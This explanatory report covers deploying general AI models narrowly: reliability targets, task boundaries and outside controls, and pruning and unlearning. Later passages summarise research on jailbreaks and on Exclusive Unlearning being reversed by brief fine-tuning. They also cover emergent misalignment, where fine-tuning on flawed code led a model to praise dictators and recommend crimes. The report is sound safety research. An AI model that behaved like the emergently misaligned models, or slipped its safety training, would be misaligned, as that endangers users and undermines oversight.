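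The formula is too pessimistic when an agent can recover from its mistakes. In Ritchie and colleagues' tests, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the retailer's database spelled as one word. Several models searched for the two-word name, found nothing and told the customer the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found nothing at first, but it treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its effective rate rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

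Zhao found an effect in the opposite direction. In four experiments on two openly available reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the instructions seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. The task was artificial and the models were not the strongest available, so the size of the effect may be different for a commercial agent. Still, a company that measures s in short trials and raises it to the hundredth power may overestimate the chance of completing a hundred steps correctly.

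### Task length and the half-life model

People often can't say how many steps a job has, but they can usually say how long it takes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned the step formula into one about time. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and its 50% time horizon, T, is its half-life. For a task that takes a human time t,

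success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. An agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

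METR's measured 80% horizons have been shorter than the half-life model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with a prediction of 19 minutes. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, compared with a prediction of 44 minutes.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve, a Weibull distribution, has an extra parameter k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. The fitted value of k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for the humans in METR's tests. With k at 0.6, an agent does better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts,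 but worse on short ones. For the agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours, the 99% horizon shrinks from ten minutes to 37 seconds.

Few companies would want to hand over tasks that take 37 seconds, but that figure is very uncertain. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the curve used. METR (2026) warns that, with its two-parameter fit, a model's improvement on much longer tasks can lower its estimated 80% horizon.

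Zhao also disputes the conclusion that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, but some tasks are harder per minute than others, the combined results look exactly like a falling rate. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao obtained a k of 0.53 in one simulation of it. A company choosing tasks doesn't have to settle the dispute. If tasks do vary this way, an average curve for tasks of a given length will be wrong for most of them, and a job that takes an hour may be far safer to delegate than one that takes ten minutes.

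The latest time horizons are much longer and harder to measure. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It introduced longer tasks for its November update, but people's times on them are mostly estimates. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but does not give the success rate. Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September's best models, compared with about nine minutes for work inside Google.

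Estimates of how long people take add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change how fast they grow. At Faisal's figure of one doubling every 3.6 months, the half-life model implies that in about a year agents will handle tasks with 99.9% reliability that are as long as those they handle with 99% reliability today. This projection assumes a constant failure rate, an assumption Ord has since abandoned.

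Time horizons are most useful for deciding whether to cut a job into shorter pieces. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from two minutes to half an hour, then rises steadily. Cutting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces, with a check after each, should therefore help a good deal. Going further, to three-minute pieces, should make each piece only slightly easier while requiring many more checks.

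### Targets from industrial safety and aviation

Engineers in older fields set much stricter targets than the 99.9% for bank details. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Rabanser and colleagues give the requirement for SIL 4, the strictest, as a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. Engineers more often quote a range of one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 each time the system has to act. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is one a century for a fleet that flies ten million hours a year.

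The principle behind these numbers, that the permitted failure rate falls as the harm grows, also suits AI. The numbers themselves are harder to transfer, partly because of their units. An emergency shutdown system may have to act once in several years, while a popular chatbot might answer a million requests a day. If one in every 100,000 answers failed dangerously, the chatbot would produce ten dangerous failures a day. A rate per flight hour also has no obvious equivalent for a model that runs thousands of conversations at once.

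Engineers also define in advance what counts as a dangerous failure. A shutdown valve either closes or doesn't, and US nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor can fail. Nobody can list all the ways a general model might answer an open question badly. Unlike flight-critical software, a language model can give different answers to the same request, and its failure rate depends on what people type. Even if a company agreed on a unit for measuring the failure rate and a definition of failure, showing that a model met such a reliability target could take more trials than the company could ever run.

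A backup adds less reliability when it fails for the same reasons as the main system. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million uses if their failures are independent. If a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, they fail together about once in 10,000 uses. Two copies of one language model share their training and therefore many of their mistakes, so a second copy may add very little reliability.

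A company can avoid some of these difficulties by applying the strict target to a simpler part of the system. Suppose a model proposes settings for a hospital pump, and a separate device with a fixed maximum dose blocks anything above it. If the model proposes an overdose once in 1,000 uses, the device fails to block one once in 10,000 occasions, and the two failures are independent, an overdose reaches a patient once in ten million uses. Engineers know how to build and test such a device. It cannot stop a wrong dose below the maximum, however, so the model must still be reliable enough to keep errors that no fixed rule can catch acceptably rare.

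## Drawing a boundary around a general model

After a company chooses a task and a reliability target, its model can still do many other things. The company has to write down the task's limits, then build software that keeps the model within them. Makers of self-driving cars have been writing down limits of this kind for years.

### The operational design domain

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the state's rules for test cars, lists geographic area, type of road, speed range, weather and time of day among those conditions. A taxi service might choose to drive only on the streets of one city, at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, but not in snow.

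The rules also cover a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state, such as a stop at the roadside, that the car enters by itself if its driving system fails or a human driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The domain also determines what the manufacturer has to test. Under newer rules from the California DMV, a company that wants to deploy a car must certify at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads throughout the intended domain, so miles driven only on sunny motorways wouldn't qualify a car for city streets at night.

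A task boundary for a language model can have the same structure, but its conditions are harder to state. A car can measure its own speed, but no instrument can determine with certainty whether a message is "a question about refunds". Conditions that ordinary software can check, such as whether the customer has logged in, are safer. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes a comparable document for AI agents, an "Agentic Job Description", which sets out the information an agent has, where it can act and how people verify and approve its work.

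### From a vague purpose to a testable boundary

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to handle refunds, and the manager first defines its task as "help customers with refunds and keep them happy". Nobody could test whether an assistant stays within that task, because it could include paying for a lamp that the customer broke or promising a discount on the next ten orders. Voloshin (2026), in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, imagines a small jewellery maker that tells its agent to "increase visibility", and the agent then promises large retailers more pieces than the business can produce.

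Researchers often leave their rules just as vague. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no rules, and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only five had checkable rules that applied to all of an agent's tasks, and all five tested agents built for one domain, such as airline bookings. A single domain has few enough tasks and tools that someone can list the rules in advance, which is itself an advantage of narrow deployment.

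The shop's manager could replace the first draft with this:

| Part of the boundary | Rule |
|---|---|
| Users | Customers who have logged in |
| Inputs | Typed messages in English, with no attachments |
| Data | That customer's own orders from the past 90 days, without card numbers |
| Actions | Look up an order, refund it to the original card, reply, or pass the case to staff |
| Conditions | The parcel arrived no more than 30 days ago, and the warehouse has scanned the return |
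| Spending | Up to $50 per customer in any 30 days without approval, and $2,000 a day in total |
| Duration | Twelve steps or ten minutes per conversation |
| Handover | Any request outside these limits, any mention of injury or legal action, or a customer who asks for a person |

The manager can now test each rule with a case on either side of it, such as refunds of $49.99 and $50.01. The $50 limit applies to a customer's total refunds because, if it applied to each refund separately, someone with a $120 order could ask for three refunds of $40 and never need approval.

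The spending limits also reduce how reliable the assistant has to be. Suppose handling a request correctly saves the shop $4 of staff time, and the worst error is to pay a refund the customer wasn't owed. The break-even success rate is 50/(4 + 50), or about 93%, with a $50 limit, and 99.2% with a $500 limit. The daily cap protects against repeated errors. If customers discover wording that gets them a refund for anything, the shop loses at most $2,000 before payments stop for the day. But on the day of a product recall, the same cap would delay refunds that customers are owed.

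Some rules are hard to enforce with ordinary code. Hong and colleagues examined 126 rules for an airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 74% of them. Nearly all of those needed only a simple check, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the customer's name. The other rules mostly concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation or common sense. One airline rule told the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. A programmer could block compensation until the customer typed the word "compensation", but this would turn away someone who wrote "I want money for the delay". Language models wrote the medical rules, so the share that code can enforce may be different in a real hospital.

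### Enforcing the boundary from outside the model

The easiest way to apply the boundary is to paste it into the model's instructions. Hong and colleagues tried this with the airline agent, and GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of the 50 tasks. The older GPT-4o did so in 52%. The researchers then added code that rejected any forbidden action before it took effect. Violations necessarily fell to zero, because the code blocked exactly the violations the researchers were counting.

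The effect on usefulness is more informative. GPT-5's success rate rose from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks, from 59% to 72% on the car tasks, and from 59% to 67% on the medical records tasks. The airline result could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. When the code rejects an action, it returns a message naming the rule it broke, and the agent can often find a permitted way to finish the task. Controls that restrict the agent more reduce its usefulness more clearly.

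In a fixed workflow, people set the sequence of steps and the model carries out only some of them. The shop's code could look up the order, have the model sort the customer's reason into one of six categories, calculate the refund, pay it or pass the case to staff, and have the model write the reply. The model can't skip the eligibility check or invent a remedy, though it can still choose the wrong category. The workflow handles requests poorly when they don't fit the sequence, such as one from a customer who wants to exchange one item, return another and complain about a third.

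Limits on tools and permissions make some actions impossible. The refund assistant needs a tool that refunds one order to the original card, rather than general access to the payment system. In Hong and colleagues' medical test, GPT-5 broke rules in 39% of tasks when it had generic tools that could send any request to the records system, and in 23% when it had eight specific tools. Its success rate was also lower with the specific tools (59% compared with 64%) until the researchers added their checks.

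Permissions may also have to cover combinations of tools. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with developers at IBM. One described an agent that must never combine a confidential sales database with Google Search, because a search could send the data outside the company. Another said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product is.

Limits on steps, time and spending stop errors from piling up, though they don't make any single action safer. With a limit of twelve steps, an assistant that keeps searching for a missing order gives up instead of running all night. The same limit cuts off some unusual but legitimate cases. It can also stop the assistant after it has paid a refund but before it has recorded the payment, so the next run pays again. The shop's programmers have to make sure the two steps happen together or not at all.

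Validation checks a result before it takes effect. Code can confirm that a refund equals the price the customer paid, and it can send a standard confirmation instead of one the model writes. Wording matters even when the model can't move money. Hong and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. But standard wording can't answer unforeseen questions. If the model writes freely, a person or another system has to check its text. A second model can look for invented facts, but it also makes mistakes. In Lee and colleagues' study, 17 of the 35 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls also relied on language models.

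Finally, the assistant can abstain, declining to act and passing the case to a person or a fallback. Code can force it to abstain, for example on any refund above the limit. The model can also choose to abstain, but then the shop depends on the model recognising its own uncertainty. Models do this to some extent. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautioned that it may not stop at the right moments.

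Abstention creates work for staff. If the assistant hands 30% of 1,000 daily requests to the shop's staff and each takes six minutes, they have 30 hours of extra work a day. When nobody is on duty, the assistant also needs its own minimal risk condition. For refunds this is easy, because the assistant can leave the money where it is and tell the customer when a person will reply. An agent halfway through moving a company's database may have no equally safe way to stop.

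### Different levels of autonomy for different actions

The handover rules also determine how much autonomy the assistant has, and one task boundary can set different levels for different actions. Feng and colleagues name their five levels of autonomy after the role of the user who makes a request, but the roles fit the shop's staff too. For refunds above $50, staff are approvers, because the assistant prepares everything and waits for them to sign off. For smaller refunds, they are closer to observers, the role at the highest level, who can read an agent's activity log and use an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise change what it does.

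To find out how much human involvement an agent needs, Feng and colleagues suggest first running it alone on a set of tasks. If it misses the target success rate, the testers repeat the tasks with a person who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. This procedure shows how much help is enough when the helper is paying attention, but they point out that in daily use, reviewers may lose interest and approve everything.

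### What companies do in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how companies restrict their agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had built agents, 14 with agents in production and six with agents in pilot use. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use.

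Most of these agents had little freedom. About 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows. One team's agent, which helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It makes its own choices only within each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox, where the agent couldn't damage live systems.

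The teams also limited the consequences of errors in other ways. An agent that helped engineers investigate faults could write reports but not change the live system. Another had only the access rights of the employee using it. About half of the agents in the survey served a company's own staff. Some interviewed teams said they had started internally because mistakes did less harm there and experts could notice them. Of the practitioners who answered a question about evaluation, 74% had people check the agent's output.

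The models themselves were general and capable. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed-source models, and ten named models from Anthropic or OpenAI that were among the best available at the time. Fourteen used their models without further training. Teams generally tried the most powerful models they could get and picked the one that worked best, because running it cost little compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time it saved.

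These percentages are rough. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, which would leave a margin of about 12 percentage points either way even if the sample were random, and it wasn't. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through professional contacts and advertised the survey at events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, at an industry meetup and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers advise against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also studied only agents that had reached users. Teams whose agents failed may have used the same controls, so the study can't show that short workflows caused the success.

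In a study published in 2026, Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who worked on different products. Fifteen had made their agents less adaptable by fixing some actions, responses or output formats in advance. Fourteen validated results, nine controlled access to data and tools, eight limited which tools the agent could use or how it used them, and seven required human approval. Each developer analysed the controls for only one risk, so the counts probably understate how many used each control.

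One of the 35 developers said their team had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries. The team wanted a more adaptable product, but the results became harder to repeat, so it went all the way back to a "predefined workflow". Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful, and 22 mentioned the engineering cost of adding and maintaining controls. All 35 had already worked on risks in their products, so other developers may restrict their agents less.

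More recent figures are harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis in which Claude classified nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where approving every step is least practical.

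*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that by October, 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and only 49% could audit everything their agents did. The 70% figure doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's, because an organisation can require approval for most actions and waive it for a few. The audit figure is more worrying, since a company that can't reconstruct what its agent did can't tell whether the agent stayed inside its boundary.

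Other companies have been adding restrictions. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) attributes new limits on autonomy to fear of rogue agents. In November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) described banks placing similar limits on their own agents. Neither report shows how common these limits are.

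### How easily a company can remove the limit

Most of the narrow deployments in these studies are general models with controls around them. Controls in ordinary code can hold up well against the model and its users. If the $50 limit is in the payment software, users can't raise it by persuading the model.

The same controls do little to restrain the company that owns them. In a few minutes, an engineer can raise the refund limit from 50 to 500, add a tool or delete an approval step. The model will attempt the wider job immediately, without retraining. A higher refund limit calls for a more reliable assistant, but changing the limit doesn't improve the assistant's reliability.

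Controls that are easy to loosen are also easy to tighten when something goes wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes a way to block an agent partway through a task from changing data while still letting it read data, so the company doesn't have to abandon the work.

A company can make its limits on a model slower to loosen than to tighten. It can store them where the product team can't edit them alone, require a second person to approve any loosening, and treat a new model or tool as a new deployment that needs testing. Feng and colleagues propose a similar rule for their autonomy certificates, which become invalid when an agent's tools or surroundings change and stay so until the developer renews them. A company's managers can still drop its own rules, as they can any internal policy.

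## Making the model itself narrow

Nobody can give a narrow model a wider job by editing a setting, as they could with a general model that has controls around it, and someone who copied the narrow model would get only its one skill. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, add that narrow models may have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier for researchers to understand and check.

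Developers can train a model on data about one task from the start, or they can take a general model and remove what the task doesn't need. The first method clearly works for some tasks, such as filtering spam. Tasks that involve language are harder, and the strongest systems in most subjects are general models.

### Training on narrow data from the start

A model trained only on insurance letters would have to learn grammar, arithmetic and what a hospital is from them. Michaud and colleagues studied this problem with an artificial task in which they controlled how skills build on one another.

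Each example contains a string of 64 zeros and ones. In a simple task, the network has to determine whether the number of ones in four particular positions is odd or even, and it has to learn from examples which positions count. There are four simple tasks, each with its own four positions, and extra digits at the start of the string show which task to do. In the combined task, the network has to determine whether the number of ones across all 16 positions is odd or even.

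A network that can do the simple tasks has an easy way to do the combined one, because it only has to combine four odd-or-even answers. A network that can't do them faces a much larger search, since there are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64 but nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16. Partial progress doesn't help, because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing.

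When the researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mix of all five tasks, 27 learned the combined task, typically within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks they trained on the combined task alone learned it within two billion examples. A likely explanation is that the successful networks work out the answers to the four simple tasks in one layer and combine them in the next. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded.

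Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real work. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. But there is some evidence that language tasks do need broad training. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch on only about 52,000 examples of medical instructions and answers. It never learned to produce basic language and scored close to zero, though a much larger medical dataset might give better results.

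Even developers with a large collection of specialised text add general text. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, built a family of models called Lang1 for NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They trained the models on a mix of 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from patient records and 627 billion from the internet, so nearly nine tenths of the training text had no special connection to hospitals.

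### Pruning and distillation

Even if a language model has to learn broadly, a developer can try to make it narrow afterwards. One way is pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network, usually neurons (the small units whose combined activity produces its output). Another is distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one on chosen material.

Pruning a network down to one skill is harder when its skills are entangled, meaning that they rely partly on the same neurons. Michaud and colleagues found such entanglement in networks they had trained on two unrelated families of odd-or-even tasks. To keep only one family, they measured how much deleting each neuron changed the network's performance on it, then deleted the least important neurons first. After deleting as many as they could without permanently losing the skill they wanted, they could often still recover some of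 the unwanted one. The amount of entanglement varied with the random values from which training began, so a developer couldn't know in advance how cleanly pruning would separate the skills.

Additional training can separate the skills. The researchers trained the network on the wanted skill while minimizing

prediction error + λ × (total size of the neurons' weights)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the size of each neuron's weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. When a neuron contributes little to the wanted skill, its weights add more to the penalty than they take off the loss, so training shrinks them towards zero. After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

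They had less success at separating skills in a language model. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to specialise it in predicting Python code, then retrained it briefly on Python. For a given size and accuracy, this took much less data than training a new model or distilling one from a larger Llama. But once the model was retrained, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the model has no distinct group of Python neurons, or at least none that their method could find. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show that the models lost other knowledge, such as Roman history or chemistry.

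Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, found that it matters a great deal which neurons are deleted. In models already specialised in mathematics or programming, they ranked neurons by how much more active they were on that work than on general questions and conversation. Deleting the top 10% destroyed the specialised skill but left performance on the other tasks relatively stable. Deleting from the bottom of the ranking damaged the skill less than deleting at random. The two studies may not conflict, because Siam and colleagues compared the methods before retraining, while Michaud and colleagues compared them afterwards.

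Pruning also damages the skill the developer wants to keep. Siam and colleagues' larger mathematics model solved 94% of test problems before pruning, 86% after they removed 20% of the neurons in the layers they pruned, and 58% after they removed 35%. Retraining raised the last two scores to 88% and 74%. With 30% removed and no retraining, the model repeated itself endlessly at the end of nearly every answer, though often after solving the problem correctly.

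Most research on pruning aims to save computing power, not to make models narrow. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, removed a quarter of the parameters of another Llama model for each of three jobs: summarising Korean legal texts, answering English medical questions and judging the tone of Chinese shopping reviews. The pruned models kept 92%, 83% and 94% of the original performance. In a broader set of tests, specialised versions of the same model also kept about four fifths of its average score on general benchmarks. This helps users who want a cheaper model, but it means the specialised versions are still fairly general.

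Michaud and colleagues note that whether developers can build strong narrow models depends on how general models work. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to extract just one of them. If its abilities instead come from one general method of reasoning, a narrow model may never be as good as the general one.

### Exclusive Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove abilities from a model. Developers usually supply examples of what the model should forget, such as harmful questions and answers, but they can't list every possible harmful request. In April 2026, Sasaki and colleagues instead specified only what the model should keep and trained it to forget everything else.

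First, the model generates a large amount of varied text, which serves as a sample of what it knows. Training then minimizes a forgetting loss, the average log-probability that the model gives to its own text:

L_forget = average of log p(x), for text x that the model writes

Lowering this number makes the model less likely to write what it would otherwise have written. The loss is lowest when every word in the vocabulary is equally likely at every point, which makes the output gibberish. The researchers also tried text from Wikipedia and from a large public collection, but the model's own text worked best.

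On its own, the forgetting loss would destroy the medical ability too. Training therefore also minimizes a retention loss on medical instructions and answers:

L_retain = average of −log p(x), for text x from the medical set

The minus sign reverses the effect, so the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those in the set. The full objective combines the two:

L = λ × L_forget + (1 − λ) × L_retain

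Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary medical fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples), while setting it to 1 leaves nothing to protect the medical ability. Sasaki and colleagues used 0.6 for three of their four models and 0.95 for the fourth. The results changed little over a wide range of values.

Finally, when someone uses the model, software measures how close its output is to gibberish and replaces output that is close enough with a fixed refusal. This software is another control outside the model, but someone who removed it would mostly get gibberish rather than a hidden ability.

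The researchers compared the original Llama-3.2-1B with a version that had only ordinary medical fine-tuning and a version that had gone through Exclusive Unlearning. They tested the models on two sets of harmful questions and two sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training.

| Result for Llama-3.2-1B | Original | Medical fine-tuning only | Exclusive Unlearning |
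|---|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple-choice accuracy | 36.7% | 38.2% | 36.1% |
| Harmful answers, plain questions | 7.0% and 8.8% | 16.0% and 19.4% | 0% and 0% |
| Harmful answers, jailbreaks | 52.5% and 51.1% | 48.6% and 52.6% | 0% and 0.3% |

The medical score hardly changed, and the harmful answers almost disappeared. When GPT-5 graded written answers to medical instructions out of five, the unlearned model scored 3.78, compared with 3.79 for the fine-tuned model and 3.26 for the original. But the original was a weak medical model, since random guessing on a four-option question gets 25%. The study's largest model, with seven billion parameters, fell from 50.6% to 47.5% on the medical questions, while its harmful answers to jailbreaks fell from over 26% to 0.3% or less. These results don't show how the method would affect models as large as those companies now use.

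The models also lost many harmless abilities, as the researchers intended. The largest model solved 71% of school mathematics problems before and fewer than 1% after. The smallest still answered 41% of easy science questions, down from 59%. The general questions it could still answer were often about biology or health, because it represents them in much the same way as medical questions. There is therefore no sharp boundary between the medical knowledge the model keeps and the other knowledge it loses. For the same reason, a model might still be able to answer harmful questions that closely resemble ordinary medical ones, and low scores on general sets of harmful questions wouldn't rule that out.

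The forgetting was also easy to reverse. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, the rate of harmful answers rose to about 40%. They conclude that unlearning had suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and recommend the method only for models that nobody will train further.

A clinic that runs such a model on its own servers can follow that advice, but could also undo the unlearning by accident, for example by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred letters in a new format. A developer that releases the model for anyone to download cannot control further training. The same weakness would complicate treaty verification, because a model that was narrow when inspected might not be narrow a week later.

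### Specialised and general models at the same task

A company has less reason to make a model narrow if a general model does the job better. Medicine provides the most comparisons between the two. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with 345 million parameters, trained on clinical text, substantially outperformed larger general models that received only instructions and examples in the prompt. General models have improved greatly since then, and in recent comparisons, which type does better depends on the kind of work.

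Google's MedGemma is a medical version of its general model Gemma 3. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, compared it with Gemma 3 and with much larger general models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the accuracy scores for the 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and Gemma 3:

| Test | MedGemma | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
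|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing-exam questions | 86.2% | 74.9% | 93.9% |
| Harder expert questions | 25.7% | 15.7% | 43.1% |
| Photographs of skin conditions | 71.7% | 66.9% | 81.0% |
| Tissue slides | 71.6% | 42.2% | 42.7% |
| Retinal images | 75.3% | 20.3% | 27.7% |

Medical training improved every score, but the larger general model was still better at the exam questions and the skin photographs. MedGemma's large lead on slides and retinas is partly due to its training on other images from the same collections. It also outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, by a smaller margin, on two sets of chest X-rays that were not used in its training.

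Specialised models do best at predictions that depend on a particular kind of record. A one-billion-parameter Lang1 model, trained on medical text, was fine-tuned on five prediction tasks, including readmission within 30 days and refused insurance claims. It scored 3.64% to 6.75% higher at ranking cases by risk than general models up to 70 times its size that had received the same fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, both specialised and general models did poorly on four of the five tasks. Fine-tuning on the hospital's own task therefore seems to matter more than training on medical text, although the medical text made the fine-tuning more efficient.

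General models tend to do better on open-ended work. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and was among the best at naming specific disorders. But it scored 81.7% on planning a patient's care, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2%. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on new photographs of wounds. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, and neither version of MedGemma did better than plain Gemma 3.

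These comparisons don't isolate the effect of specialising, because the models also differ in age and size. *BRIDGE* (2025) found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts on clinical text, partly because their developers had started from outdated models and trained them on journal articles rather than patient records. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports a similar result and warns against concluding from it that medical fine-tuning doesn't work. But a hospital has to choose among the models that exist. A specialised model can also fall behind when a better general model comes out, unless its developers repeat the specialised training.

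Specialising can make a model less reliable as well as less accurate. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a medical version of it. The medical version understood medical jargon less well and was more overconfident about it. A clinic that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would miss more errors with such a model.

Most of the successful specialist models are not narrow. Google deliberately kept Gemma 3's general abilities in MedGemma, and Lang1's training data was mostly internet text. Their results support specialising a model to improve its performance, but they don't show that a model can lose its other abilities and still match the best general models.

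### Wider effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the same code was presented as teaching material for a security course, so the flawed code alone can't explain it.

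The cause of this broad misbehaviour is disputed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes it to a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning and resembles a character the model can play. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases.

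In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 12 combinations of model and training data. They found that models misbehaved more on questions whose internal representation was closer to that of the training examples. The correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73. They found no general pattern that carried over from one misaligned model to another, and they reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the effect as broad but uneven. They could partly predict which questions would lead to misbehaviour from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

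If one shared pattern causes the misbehaviour, a company that fine-tunes its own models may be able to block it in advance. If Li and colleagues are right, the misbehaviour will be most common on requests similar to the training data, which make up most of what a narrow deployment receives.

The training data in these experiments were harmful by design, and few companies would choose such data. But a software firm that fine-tunes a model on its own old code might include many security flaws without knowing it. Harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. In Sasaki and colleagues' experiments, ordinary medical fine-tuning made all four models more likely to answer harmful questions asked plainly. A clinic that fine-tunes a model to write better letters therefore has to test it again on requests unrelated to letters.

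## Testing whether the system meets its target

An accounts department that needs 99.9% of its bank-detail changes to be right has to test the system on enough of its own cases to rule out an error rate above 0.1%. It can't establish this from a benchmark score or a few trouble-free weeks. A stricter target requires more test cases.

### The 3/n rule

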